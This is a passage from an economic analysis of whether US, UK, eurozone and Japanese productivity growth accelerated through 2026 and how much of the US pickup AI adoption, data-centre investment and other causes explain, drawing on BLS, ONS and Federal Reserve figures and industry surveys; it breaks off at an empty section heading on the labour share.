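The day after the briefing came out, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published figures that a government shutdown had delayed by two months. *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2025, Preliminary* (2026) reported that US productivity grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, with output up 5.4% and hours up 0.5%. BLS also raised its second-quarter estimate to 4.1%. Two consecutive quarters above 4% looked like the acceleration that Oxford Economics had said was missing, but productivity was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier, which was slower growth than the 2.8% average then published for 2024.

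Both readings can be right, because the 4.9% is an annualised rate for the third quarter alone, while the 1.9% covers four quarters. Without annualising, productivity grew by about 1.0% in the second quarter and 1.2% in the third, or 2.2% over the two together. For the four-quarter rate to be 1.9%, productivity must have fallen by about 0.3% over the previous two quarters, so part of the later growth made up for that fall.

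Tariffs probably explain part of the dip. Productivity grew at an annualised rate of 0.3% over the first half of 2025, despite the strong second quarter, according to *Q3 2025*, Fleming's analysis of the BLS release. Imports had surged early in the year, presumably because companies were buying before tariffs took effect. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP because it measures only domestic production. The imported goods should also be counted in inventories or sales, which offsets the subtraction, but if some are counted late, measured output dips and then rebounds. US GDP fell at an annualised rate of 0.6% in the first quarter, then grew at 3.8% in the second and 4.3% in the third.

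The four-quarter rate is a better test because short dips and rebounds largely cancel out over a year, while continuing replacement would keep adding to growth. Fleming also warned against relying on the latest figure because "one quarter does not a trend make". But he noted that even 1.9% was faster than the 1.5% trend between the 2007–09 recession and the pandemic.

Comparing 1.9% with 2.8% overstates the slowdown, because the two figures measure growth differently. The annual average compares productivity in all of 2024 with all of 2023, so it includes some growth from 2023. In the latest BLS figures, the annual average for 2024 is 3.2%, but the four-quarter rate had fallen to 2.6% by the end of that year.

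The better measure still supported Oxford Economics on 8 January, but by March it no longer did. That month, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Fourth Quarter and Annual Averages 2025, Preliminary* (2026) put growth over the four quarters to the end of 2025 at 2.8%, after the annual job-count correction lowered the bureau's estimates of hours worked. The bureau has since revised that figure to 2.4%.

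### US productivity from 2024 to 2026

The table shows the latest estimates, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Preliminary* (2026).

| Quarter | Annualised quarterly rate | Four-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, first | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| 2024, second | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| 2024, third | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| 2024, fourth | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 2025, first | −0.1% | 2.3% |
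| 2025, second | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| 2025, third | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| 2025, fourth | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 2026, first | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 2026, second | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 2026, third (preliminary) | 3.6% | 2.1% |

The slowdown that Oxford Economics described is still present in the revised data, but it is milder than it looked in January. Four-quarter productivity growth fell from 3.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 2.3% in early 2025, and it never fell as low as the 1.5% that BLS originally published.

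From the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2026, business output grew by 7.3% while hours worked grew by only 0.7%. AI replacing workers could produce this pattern, but so could anything else that raises output while employers hire few people.

BLS also publishes productivity figures for two narrower groups of businesses, nonfinancial corporations and manufacturers. Nonfinancial corporations produce about half of GDP, and BLS calculates their output from costs and incomes, so this measure is a partial check on the headline figure. Manufacturing output comes from separate industry data.

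| Annual productivity growth | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonfarm business (headline) | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Nonfinancial corporations | 1.1% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Manufacturing | −0.4% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The corporate figures also show that growth sped up in 2024 and then slowed a little. Manufacturing did better in 2025 than in the two previous years, but its productivity grew by only 0.4% over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026.

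### Is US growth faster than before the pandemic?

US productivity grew by 2.2% a year from the fourth quarter of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5% a year from the fourth quarter of 2007 to the fourth quarter of 2019. An hour of work now produces almost 5% more than it would have if growth had stayed at 1.5%. But 2.2% is the average since 1947, so growth has returned to its long-run rate after 12 unusually slow years.

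The answer also depends heavily on the starting date. Because productivity fell in 2022, growth looks fast if we start from that year and slow if we start from the year before:

| Period | Average productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2021 to 2025, annual averages | about 1.5% |
| 2022 to 2025, annual averages | about 2.5% |

More than a third of the total gain since late 2019 had occurred by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A comparison that starts in 2022 omits the decline but includes the recovery from it. BLS starts at the end of 2019 because that was the last business-cycle peak, which makes its comparison the fairest of the three.

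Even the gap between 2.2% and 1.5%, 0.7 percentage points over almost seven years, could be due to chance. If quarterly growth varies as much as it did from 2000 to 2015, the gap over a period of that length would have to be about 1.1 points to stand out clearly. US productivity growth is probably faster than before the pandemic, but these figures aren't enough to be confident of it.

### Is US growth still rising?

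The annualised and four-quarter growth rates in the quarterly table moved in opposite directions during 2026. The annualised rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% and then 3.6%, while the four-quarter rate fell from 2.8% to 2.3% and then 2.1%. The four-quarter rate fell in the third quarter because 3.6% growth replaced the 4.5% of a year earlier in the calculation.

The reverse could easily happen next, with the four-quarter rate rising while quarterly growth slows. Growth was only 1.2% in the fourth quarter of 2025, so any faster growth in the fourth quarter of 2026 will raise the four-quarter rate. If productivity grew at an annualised 2.2%, for instance, which would be slower than in the quarter before, the four-quarter rate would rise from 2.1% to about 2.3%. A rise of that size wouldn't mean that an AI boom had started.

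Looking at the first three quarters of 2026 together reduces this problem. Productivity grew at an annualised 2.3% over that period, the same as the annual average for 2025. US productivity growth seems to have settled at a little over 2%, below its 2024 rate.

Economists had already reached different conclusions in July by looking at different periods. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, calculated that productivity had grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and slightly faster recently. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, said growth had slowed in 2026, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. At the time, BLS put first-quarter growth at 0.3%, which it later raised to 1.4%. Furman and Mihov could both be right, since Furman was describing several years and Mihov a few months.

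The economist Carl Benedikt Frey was gloomier about the end of 2025. His *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) cited a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder during busy periods. By that measure, he wrote, labour productivity had grown by just 0.2% over the year. But the page he linked to is for total factor productivity, the output growth left over after counting growth in labour and capital. If his figure comes from that series, it also leaves out gains from new equipment and software, and so understates growth in output per hour. Such a measure could miss some of the replacement that the test is meant to detect, because a company that buys an AI system to replace staff is investing in capital.

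### Did US growth pick up when AI spread?

Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) find in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, that US productivity has been notably above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022. The improvement began around the time of generative AI's public release.

Companies took much longer to adopt it. Fleming cites a Census Bureau survey in which only about 10% of US companies reported using AI, about three years after ChatGPT's release. The share then jumped to 17.4%, largely because the bureau had begun asking about AI use in any business function, not just in producing goods and services. It is hard to see how so few users could have caused a turn in national productivity in 2022 or early 2023.

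The later timing also gives little support to the idea that AI started the pickup. Four-quarter growth peaked at 3.5% in mid-2024 and was 2.1% in the third quarter of 2026, when far more companies were using AI and the systems were much more capable. This doesn't rule out an effect, because AI's contribution could have been growing while other influences faded. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve Board economists, attributes the pickup mostly to factors that came before generative AI spread.

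### The United Kingdom

In Britain, the answer changed when the Office for National Statistics (ONS) changed how it measures hours. It used to rely on the Labour Force Survey, which asks people about their work. *Q4 2025*, McKeogh's commentary on the official estimate published in February 2026, reports that output per hour on that measure was 0.5% lower in the fourth quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. *Q1 2026*, by McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, reports growth of only 0.4% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026. These results fit the description "weak and volatile" well.

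But the survey had well-known problems. By August, the ONS was recommending a measure based on payroll tax records instead, according to McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles's *Q2 2026*. The Resolution Foundation's *The Macroeconomic Policy Outlook* (2026) described an "under-discussed revival" in productivity that the survey was missing.

In November 2026, the ONS adopted a new headline productivity measure that combines several sources. It starts from people's usual hours and adjusts for factors such as annual leave, sickness and unpaid overtime, instead of using the hours people report in the survey without adjustment. On this measure, productivity grew by 1.6% over the four quarters to the end of 2025, whereas the old measure had shown a fall.

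| Quarter | Output per hour, change from a year earlier | Output per worker, change from a year earlier | Output per hour, compared with 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, third | 4.1% | 1.6% | +6.2% |
| 2025, fourth | 1.6% | 1.7% | +6.3% |
| 2026, first | 1.5% | 1.4% | +7.3% |
| 2026, second | 1.7% | 1.6% | +7.5% |
| 2026, third | 2.5% | 2.0% | +8.8% |

The 4.1% in the first row is misleading. The table implies that output per hour rose by about 2.5% in the fourth quarter of 2024 alone, while output per worker was flat. Average hours must therefore have dropped suddenly, which looks more like noise in the estimates than a real change in how long people worked. That quarter inflated the growth rate until it dropped out of the comparison.

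Output per worker avoids most of this noise, and it clearly accelerated. In the third quarter of 2024 it was about 1.9% above its 2019 average, growth of only about 0.4% a year. Over the next two years it grew by about 1.8% a year. The ONS described the 2.0% growth to the third quarter of 2026 as the strongest since early 2018, excluding the pandemic.

This is a better example of recent acceleration than anything in the US figures, although part of it may be a recovery from the pandemic and the energy crisis. It is also provisional, since ONS still labels the new estimates "official statistics in development", and output per hour is only 3.4% above its 2019 level on the old survey measure, compared with 8.8% on the new one.

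The new method also raises estimates of growth before the pandemic. We can't compare the new figures for 2026 with the low growth rates ONS published for the 2010s, because part of the difference would come from the change of method.

It is too early to say whether AI contributed. *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, compared each industry's contribution to productivity growth in 2023–25 and in 2010–19. Information and communication added the most in the recent period, but less than it had in the 2010s, when statisticians credited telecoms companies with better coverage and faster broadband. Among industries that use AI, manufacturing and administrative services raised productivity, while finance lowered it. The post came out before the new headline figures, and the ONS doesn't plan to publish industry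 estimates on the new basis until March 2027.

### The eurozone and Japan

Eurozone productivity grew by 0.6% over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025, according to Eurostat figures carried by EFA News. For 2026, we can estimate productivity growth by subtracting growth in hours worked from growth in GDP. Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.6% and employment up by 0.1%* (2026) reports that second-quarter GDP was 1.2% higher than a year earlier and hours were 0.7% higher, so productivity grew by about 0.5%. In the third quarter, GDP was up 1.3% and hours were up 0.5%, according to Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% and employment stable in the euro area* (2026), so productivity grew by about 0.8%.

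A rise from 0.6% to 0.8% in a year is too small to count as an acceleration, especially as Ireland can distort the eurozone total. Ireland's figures swing widely because multinational companies record large profits and assets there. Irish GDP rose by 10.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Ireland accounts for roughly 4% of eurozone output, so that rise adds about 0.4 percentage points to eurozone GDP, even if actual activity in Ireland has barely changed.

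Productivity growth has also slowed across the wider European Union (EU), from 1.0% a year between 2010 and 2019 to 0.4% a year since, according to the Atlantic Council's *To bridge the transatlantic productivity divide, Europe needs structural reforms—and AI*. The same subtraction gives EU productivity growth of about 1.0% over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, which would return it to the already slow pace of the 2010s.

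The evidence is weakest for Japan. The ONS found that output per hour grew faster in the United Kingdom than in any other G7 economy except the United States over the ten years to 2025, so Japan's growth was slower than both. But a ten-year average doesn't show whether Japanese growth changed after 2022, so the comparison neither confirms nor contradicts what Oxford Economics saw in its chart.

### The US exception

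Several comparisons have found the United States pulling ahead in productivity. US productivity rose by about 10% from 2019 to 2024, while it largely stagnated in the United Kingdom and the eurozone, according to OECD data reported by the Financial Times and cited in Allwork.Space's *AI Is Redrawing the Global Productivity Map as the U.S. Pulls Ahead* (2026). The consultancy Capital Economics applied the same test as Oxford Economics, using output per worker from early 2022 to mid-2025. It found productivity flat or falling in most developed countries and concluded that AI was not yet replacing workers on a large scale, but it called the United States an "important exception".

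John Burn-Murdoch, the Financial Times' chief data reporter, updated the comparison in October 2026. He found that productivity had barely risen in the United Kingdom, Canada or continental Europe, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). In his account, the US rise comes largely from the technology sector and depends on flat or shrinking payrolls. It began in 2022, as interest rates were rising and well before today's AI agents.

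Companies in all these countries can buy much the same AI systems. If the systems alone could speed up national productivity, we would expect to see some effect outside the United States. Slower adoption elsewhere could explain why we don't, so the comparison doesn't show that AI has had no effect in America. But it suggests looking for a cause particular to the US economy or to how its companies use AI.

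Burn-Murdoch's finding about Britain needs updating, because ONS changed its headline measure a few weeks later. The latest four-quarter rates put the United Kingdom slightly ahead of the United States:

| Four quarters to | United States | United Kingdom | Eurozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 2.7% | 4.1% | 0.6% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.3% | 1.7% | about 0.5% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 2.5% | about 0.8% |

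These rates aren't fully comparable. The British and eurozone figures cover the whole economy, including public services, where official methods often record little productivity growth. The US figure covers only nonfarm businesses, which tends to make it higher. Comparing each economy with its own past is safer.

### Was the premise true?

Oxford Economics' claim that productivity growth "generally" wasn't accelerating was reasonable in January 2026, but it has held up better in some places than others.

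| Economy and comparison | Has growth accelerated? |
|---|---|
| United States, since 2019 compared with 2007–2019 | Probably: 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% |
| United States, four-quarter rate since 2024 | No: 2.1%, down from a peak of 3.5% |
| United Kingdom, old survey measure | No clear sign by early 2026 |
| United Kingdom, new headline measure | Yes, since late 2024 |
| Eurozone, output per hour | No: still below 1% |
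| Japan | Unclear |

The premise that productivity growth has not accelerated is strongest for the eurozone, where slow growth is still evidence against job replacement on a very large scale. Britain's figures on the new measure support it least, though the ONS could still revise them.

Whether US productivity growth has accelerated depends on the comparison period. Growth hasn't risen since 2024, which counts against a recent surge in AI replacement large enough to dominate the national figures. But growth is probably faster than before the pandemic, so we can't dismiss AI replacement without examining what caused that improvement.

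## Is AI the reason US productivity has risen?

AI has probably raised US productivity a little, but other causes seem to explain most of the increase. The part due to AI is evidence of replacement only if it came from AI taking over people's work, rather than from AI helping them work faster or drawing investment into data centres.

### Brynjolfsson's case for a take-off

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, made the best-known case that AI has raised productivity in a Financial Times article in February 2026. BLS had just cut its estimate of job growth in 2025 by about 403,000, while GDP still seemed to be growing quickly. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics*, he estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its 1.4% average over the previous decade.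 According to *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026), he thought companies were starting to benefit from years of investing in AI.

Brynjolfsson wrote before the official figures came out, and they were lower than the ones he used. BLS now puts productivity growth in 2025 at 2.3%. He also used a running estimate of 3.7% for fourth-quarter GDP growth. The first official figure was 1.4%, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, which attributes part of the weakness to a government shutdown.

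The cut in job growth also explains less than his article suggests. The 403,000 jobs are about 0.25% of US payrolls, so taking them out of 2025's job growth adds about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth, while his 2.7% is 1.3 points above the earlier average.

The timing is a bigger problem for his argument. Productivity grew by 3.2% in 2024, so growth slowed by almost a percentage point in the year he thought the benefits had begun to appear.

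Brynjolfsson cautioned that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend. Productivity growth has since held at an annualised 2.3% over the first three quarters of 2026, which is sustained but not a sharp acceleration. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that he co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI. He therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion, although anyone can check his argument against public data.

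Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, reached the opposite conclusion in the same week. He wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", and saw no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation. He also found no effect on profit margins outside the Magnificent Seven, a group of giant technology companies. Margins are a useful check because a company that replaces staff with cheaper software should become more profitable, at least until competition forces it to cut prices. Slok acknowledged that the benefits might take time to appear.

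Some economists moved towards Brynjolfsson's view as the data changed. Alex Imas originally wrote that AI's gains weren't yet visible in national statistics. In a March update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), he said a large upward revision had changed his mind. BLS has since lowered its estimate of growth for late 2025 again, which weakens that evidence a little.

Fast output growth with little hiring is also more common than Brynjolfsson's article implies. In 2025, output grew by 2.2% and employment by about 0.1%. The Economist found that output grew at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of the years since 1950.

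### Did industries that use AI grow faster?

National figures combine AI's effects with everything else that affects productivity, so several economists have compared industries instead. If AI caused the acceleration in productivity, we would expect the industries that use AI most to have contributed most to it.

Çakır Melek and Miller tested this with quarterly figures for output per hour in each industry and a Census Bureau survey of how many companies use AI. They calculated each industry's contribution to national productivity growth, which depends on the industry's productivity growth and its size. For example, an industry that produces 10% of the economy's value added and raises its productivity by 5% contributes about half a percentage point.

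In Çakır Melek and Miller's data, productivity growth rose from 1.2% a year in 2010–2019 to about 2.5% a year between the third quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2025. Industries producing about 36% of value added accounted for all of the net growth in the later period. When they added up industries' contributions from lowest to highest, the running total stayed below zero until they had included about 64% of value added. In the 2010s, the gains were spread across more of the economy.

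The four largest contributors were retail, information, professional and technical services, and real estate. AI could plausibly have helped in information and professional services, where the gains came mostly from areas such as data processing, publishing and computer systems design. It is a less obvious explanation for real estate, or for mining, which also contributed more than before.

Çakır Melek and Miller then compared AI use with how fast each industry's productivity grew. In industries where the share of companies using AI was 10 percentage points higher, productivity grew about 2 points a year faster, and AI use accounted for 19% of the variation between industries. They also compared AI use with how much each industry's contribution to national growth had risen since the 2010s, and it accounted for only about 3% of that variation. Manufacturing's contribution had risen more than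 information's, for instance, although fewer manufacturers reported using AI.

Fast-growing industries, such as software, tend to adopt AI early, which is a more likely explanation for the 2-point difference than an effect of AI. Only about 10% of US companies were using AI in 2025, based on the survey's original question, yet if the whole relationship were causal, AI would have added roughly 2 points to national productivity growth, or most of the total. Çakır Melek and Miller warn that causality could run both ways.

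The 3% result is more relevant because it concerns where the acceleration came from. It is still imperfect evidence against AI as the cause, since the survey records whether a company uses AI but not how much, and the productivity data end in mid-2025.

In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Li (2026) found much the same using data for all of 2025. AI use was highest in professional services, information, finance and education. Professional services' contribution to productivity growth had risen more than any other industry's since 2006–2019, but the contributions of the other three had not grown faster.

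Eric Basmajian, founder of EPB Research, found a much stronger pattern. He calculated that output per worker in information, professional services and finance combined had grown by about 5% a year since the end of 2022, compared with a trend of 2.2% from 2005 to 2022. In the rest of the private economy, growth rose only from 0.9% to 1.4%, according to *Human Resources Director*.

The three sectors have about 15% of jobs but produce roughly a quarter of private output, so their extra 2.8 points of growth add about 0.7 points to growth in the whole private economy. Other industries grew only half a point faster, but they produce three times as much, so they add about 0.4 points. On Basmajian's figures, AI-heavy sectors therefore account for nearly two-thirds of the pickup.

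Basmajian's result differs from Li's partly because they compare different years. Basmajian starts at the end of 2022, after a year of falling productivity, and continues into 2026. Li compares 2024–2025 with the years before the pandemic. Basmajian also measures output per worker rather than per hour. The role of AI-heavy industries therefore depends a good deal on the period chosen, as do the national figures.

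### Growing output and fewer jobs in information

The information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecoms and data processing, has the most striking figures. Its output per worker grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The post describes AI-driven gains only as a possibility.

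Productivity in the information sector was already growing fast before generative AI. It has grown by an average of about 7.7% a year since 2010, and the latest figure is about 6 percentage points above that. The baseline values the St. Louis Fed provides for its graph imply that each information employee produced about $585,000 a year in early 2024, adjusted for inflation, compared with about $143,000 for the average American worker. The sector has 1.8% of employment, so it produces about 7% of output, and an extra 6 points of growth there adds roughly 0.4 points to national productivity growth.

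That is a large effect for such a small sector. Human Resources Director calculated that output in the information sector rose by 35% between the fourth quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2026, while jobs there fell by 10%. Output per job therefore rose by 50%. About three-quarters of this gain came from higher output and the rest from the fall in jobs.

These US figures look the most like AI replacing workers. But the 10% fall in information payrolls over three and a half years is only about 320,000 jobs, or 0.2% of American employment. Even if AI had replaced every one of those workers, the effect on national productivity would have been tiny.

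Many of the losses also have another plausible cause. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, though over-hiring becomes a less convincing explanation the longer the cuts continue. Stephen Brown, an economist at Capital Economics, accepted that it probably explained the early cuts. But he noted that technology companies had kept cutting jobs while business was booming, and concluded that AI was contributing substantially to productivity growth, as Ma reported.

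The information sector also sells AI, which complicates Brown's argument. Carollo and colleagues report that the companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. When an AI company doubles its subscription revenue without doubling its staff, output per worker in the information sector rises, even if none of the company's customers have replaced any workers.

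Data centres have a similar effect, because they need a lot of equipment and few staff. In 2024, the information industry's output grew by 4.1% while its labour input fell by 0.9%, according to BLS's *Total factor productivity and related data, 2024*. Its capital input grew by 6.5%. After BLS accounted for the extra capital and the goods and services the industry bought from others, growth of only 0.8% was left. Most of that year's gain in output per worker therefore came from using more equipment, software and purchased services.

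### Other explanations for the pickup

Oxford Economics attributed America's post-pandemic productivity growth to the end of labour hoarding, as employers put underused staff back to work. This could explain a year or two of faster growth, but it seems less likely to keep productivity growing at more than 2% in 2026, because companies can only use up their spare capacity once.

The timing also suggests causes that predate capable AI. Burn-Murdoch dated the US upturn to 2022. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy* (2026) that faster growth began even earlier, with the pandemic. Workers were scarce, so companies invested in labour-saving technology. Americans also started many more businesses, and new businesses that survive tend to be more productive than established ones.

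If Barr is right, some of the pickup came from machines and software doing work that people would otherwise have done. Aggregate productivity figures can't show whether a gain came from a restaurant that installed ordering kiosks in 2021 or a call centre that installed an AI system in 2025.

#### Data-centre investment

AI is also linked to the productivity pickup through investment. According to Lichtenberg, AI hardware investment in the US national accounts is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. The Economist reported Jason Furman's estimate that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The Decoder therefore objected that Brynjolfsson might be seeing the effects of building AI infrastructure rather than of using AI.

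The objection is a good one, but spending on data centres doesn't automatically raise productivity. Construction workers and engineers add to hours worked as well as output, so output per hour rises only if their work is worth more per hour than average. The United States also imports much of the equipment, and imports don't count towards GDP. The larger effect on productivity probably comes later, when a finished data centre produces valuable services with a small staff.

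According to a Federal Reserve (2026) note published in July, the main thing to watch is whether AI's effects will stay confined to investment-led growth or spread to the labour market and productivity. The note finds that national data on output and work so far show limited signs of a broad transformation.

#### Immigration and the mix of jobs

Average productivity also rises when people in less productive jobs leave the workforce. The Economist argued that tighter immigration policy had raised it by removing many workers from farming and construction, and that a sharp fall in temporary employment had a similar effect. The headline figure excludes farms, so the loss of farm workers could not have affected it.

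The effect is probably small. If a million workers who each produced 60% as much as the average left the workforce, output per worker would rise by about 0.25%. This would be a one-time gain unless more people kept leaving. Productivity Lab's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026) describes the overall effect of lower immigration on productivity as ambiguous.

Immigration may matter more because it can distort the productivity figures. Employers can safely include unauthorised immigrants when they report their total headcount to BLS. But state unemployment insurance records require names and Social Security numbers, so they leave these workers out. BLS uses those records to correct its job count each year. The correction can therefore remove people who are still working, which understates hours and overstates productivity. Productivity Lab suggests that this effect may have grown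 in 2024 and 2025. If so, part of the revision behind Brynjolfsson's argument could be an error.

### Capital deepening and efficiency

A company can raise output per hour by giving its staff more equipment, by employing more skilled people, or by getting more from the staff and equipment it already has. Economists call the first of these capital deepening. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures the third. Together, the three add up to productivity growth:

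productivity growth ≈ capital deepening + changes in workers' skills + TFP growth

According to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output grew by 2.6% in 2025 and capital input by 2.7%. Labor productivity grew by 2.2% on this measure, so hours must have grown by about 0.4%, and capital per hour by about 2.3%. Capital makes up a little over a third of total inputs in the BLS calculation, so the growth in capital per hour, known as capital deepening, contributed about 0.9 points to productivity growth. A more skilled and experienced workforce contributed 0.4 points and TFP 0.8, according to Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running*.

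Total factor productivity (TFP) contributed 1.5 points in 2024, when productivity grew by 3.0% on the same measure. Its contribution fell by almost half in 2025, while AI use was spreading quickly. This weakens the case that AI caused productivity to take off that year, although TFP estimates for any single year are unreliable.

Li made a similar calculation for longer periods and found that productivity grew by an average of 2.5% a year from the first quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2026. The table compares the sources of that growth with those of the previous 18 years. The contribution of workers' skills is productivity growth minus the other two rows.

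| Contribution to annual growth, in points | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening and more intensive use of workers and equipment | about 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Workers' skills and experience | about 0.3 | about 0.5 |
| TFP | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Total growth in output per hour | 1.5 | 2.5 |

About 0.6 points of the one-point increase came from capital and its use, and only 0.2 from total factor productivity (TFP). In the computer boom of 1996–2004, TFP grew by 2% a year.

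These figures don't rule out replacement, because replacement itself raises capital per hour. If AI takes over the work of 50 people in the 1,000-worker economy, the remaining 950 workers share the same buildings and equipment. Productivity rises by 5.3% even without new capital. About 2 points of that would count as capital deepening and the other 3 or so as TFP.

By the same proportions, if AI needed no extra capital and nothing else affected TFP, a 0.2-point increase in TFP growth would be consistent with replacement adding about 0.3 points a year to productivity growth. That corresponds to a limit of roughly 500,000 jobs replaced a year. The limit could be higher, because AI needs expensive data centres and something else could have held TFP back. But if cheap software had replaced enough people to explain the whole pickup, TFP growth should have risen by about 0.6 points.

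The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth* (2026) asked whether the US economy had entered a lasting period of faster productivity growth. It used a statistical model that divides history into high-growth and low-growth periods and estimates the probability of being in each. At the end of 2025, the model gave a 57% chance of a high-growth period based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on total factor productivity (TFP).

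TFP also gave a weaker signal than labour productivity when the San Francisco Fed ran the model using only data up to 1997, although the computer boom was already under way. AI could be at a similar stage, which makes the lower TFP figure less discouraging. But the figures would also fit an investment boom that never raises efficiency much.

Efficiency gains were less widespread across industries in 2025 than the year before. Total factor productivity rose in 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, according to a BLS release of 20 November 2026 carried by Targeted News Service. In 2024 it rose in 13 of 21, according to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025).

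Wholesale trade led the gains in 2025. BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) shows wholesale output up 3.1% and hours down 1.2%, which raised output per hour by 4.4%. These figures look as much like replacement as the information sector's do, but wholesalers are not among the heaviest users of AI. Wholesale trade had also dragged down national productivity growth in Çakır Melek and Miller's data, which end in mid-2025, so one good year may not mean much.

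### How much companies use AI and what they report

Researchers have also asked companies directly. In February 2026, the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US network of economists, published a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that four research teams asked identical questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The teams found that 69% of companies used AI.

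*Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that nearly 90% of companies said AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, so they may have missed some of what their staff were doing with it. A national effect could also come from the other 10% of companies, especially if they are large. Still, if AI had caused a productivity boom that nine in ten companies hadn't noticed, the gains would have to be very concentrated.

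The executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they forecast that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. About half of the productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people. Cutting 0.7% of US jobs over three years would remove about 370,000 a year, which is too few to detect in national productivity figures. Employees, by contrast, expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%.

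A later US survey, reported in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), found more progress but little sign of cost-cutting. AI use was widespread but shallow. Executives said AI had already made their companies more productive, though the measured gains were smaller than the gains they perceived. The benefits seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, neither of which requires replacing staff.

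Estimates of how many companies use AI vary widely because surveys ask different people different questions. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so its figures from before and after the change are not comparable. The latest Census figure comes from Lichtenberg, and the one for the end of 2025 comes from Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The share of work hours comes from The Economist.

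| Measure of AI use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US companies, original Census question | Autumn 2025 | about 10% |
| US companies, broader Census question | End of 2025 | 18% |
| US companies, broader Census question | Latest, reported December 2026 | 25% |
| US workers using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Companies in the four-country survey | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
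| US work hours involving generative AI | Mid-2025 | 5.7% |

The Census figures are low partly because most businesses are small, and small businesses use AI less. Barr reported that about 30% of companies with more than 250 employees were using it in late 2025. In computing and publishing, the share is now above 60%.

AI use has grown under both the old and new versions of the question. Allen found that the share of companies using AI rose by 68% in the year to September 2025, before the question changed. Under the new question, the share has risen from 18% to 25% in about a year.

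The Economist estimated AI's contribution to productivity growth using the share of work hours that involve generative AI, the most useful measure for this purpose. That share rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% by mid-2025, an increase of 1.6 percentage points. A review of workplace studies had found that AI made people 15% to 30% more productive at the tasks they used it for. Multiplying the increase in share by those gains, AI added an estimated 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the year.

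The Economist considered even this estimate too high, because it assumes that people put all the time they save to productive use. The St. Louis Fed had earlier produced a similar estimate, that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024, or about half a point a year (Fortune, 2026). Fortune called this modest compared with productivity growth of 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024, but the 1.1% covers both years, so it would be more than a quarter of the two years' growth.

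These estimates suggest AI could explain a quarter to a half of the one-point pickup Li found, and less if workers waste some of the time they save. The estimates are also out of date because AI systems have become much more capable since mid-2025 and more companies use them, so the contribution may now be larger. But most of the gain in these calculations comes from people doing their existing jobs faster. In July, the Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, told Congress that AI had made workers "a bit more productive" and had not displaced them so far.

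### What the record-low labour share shows

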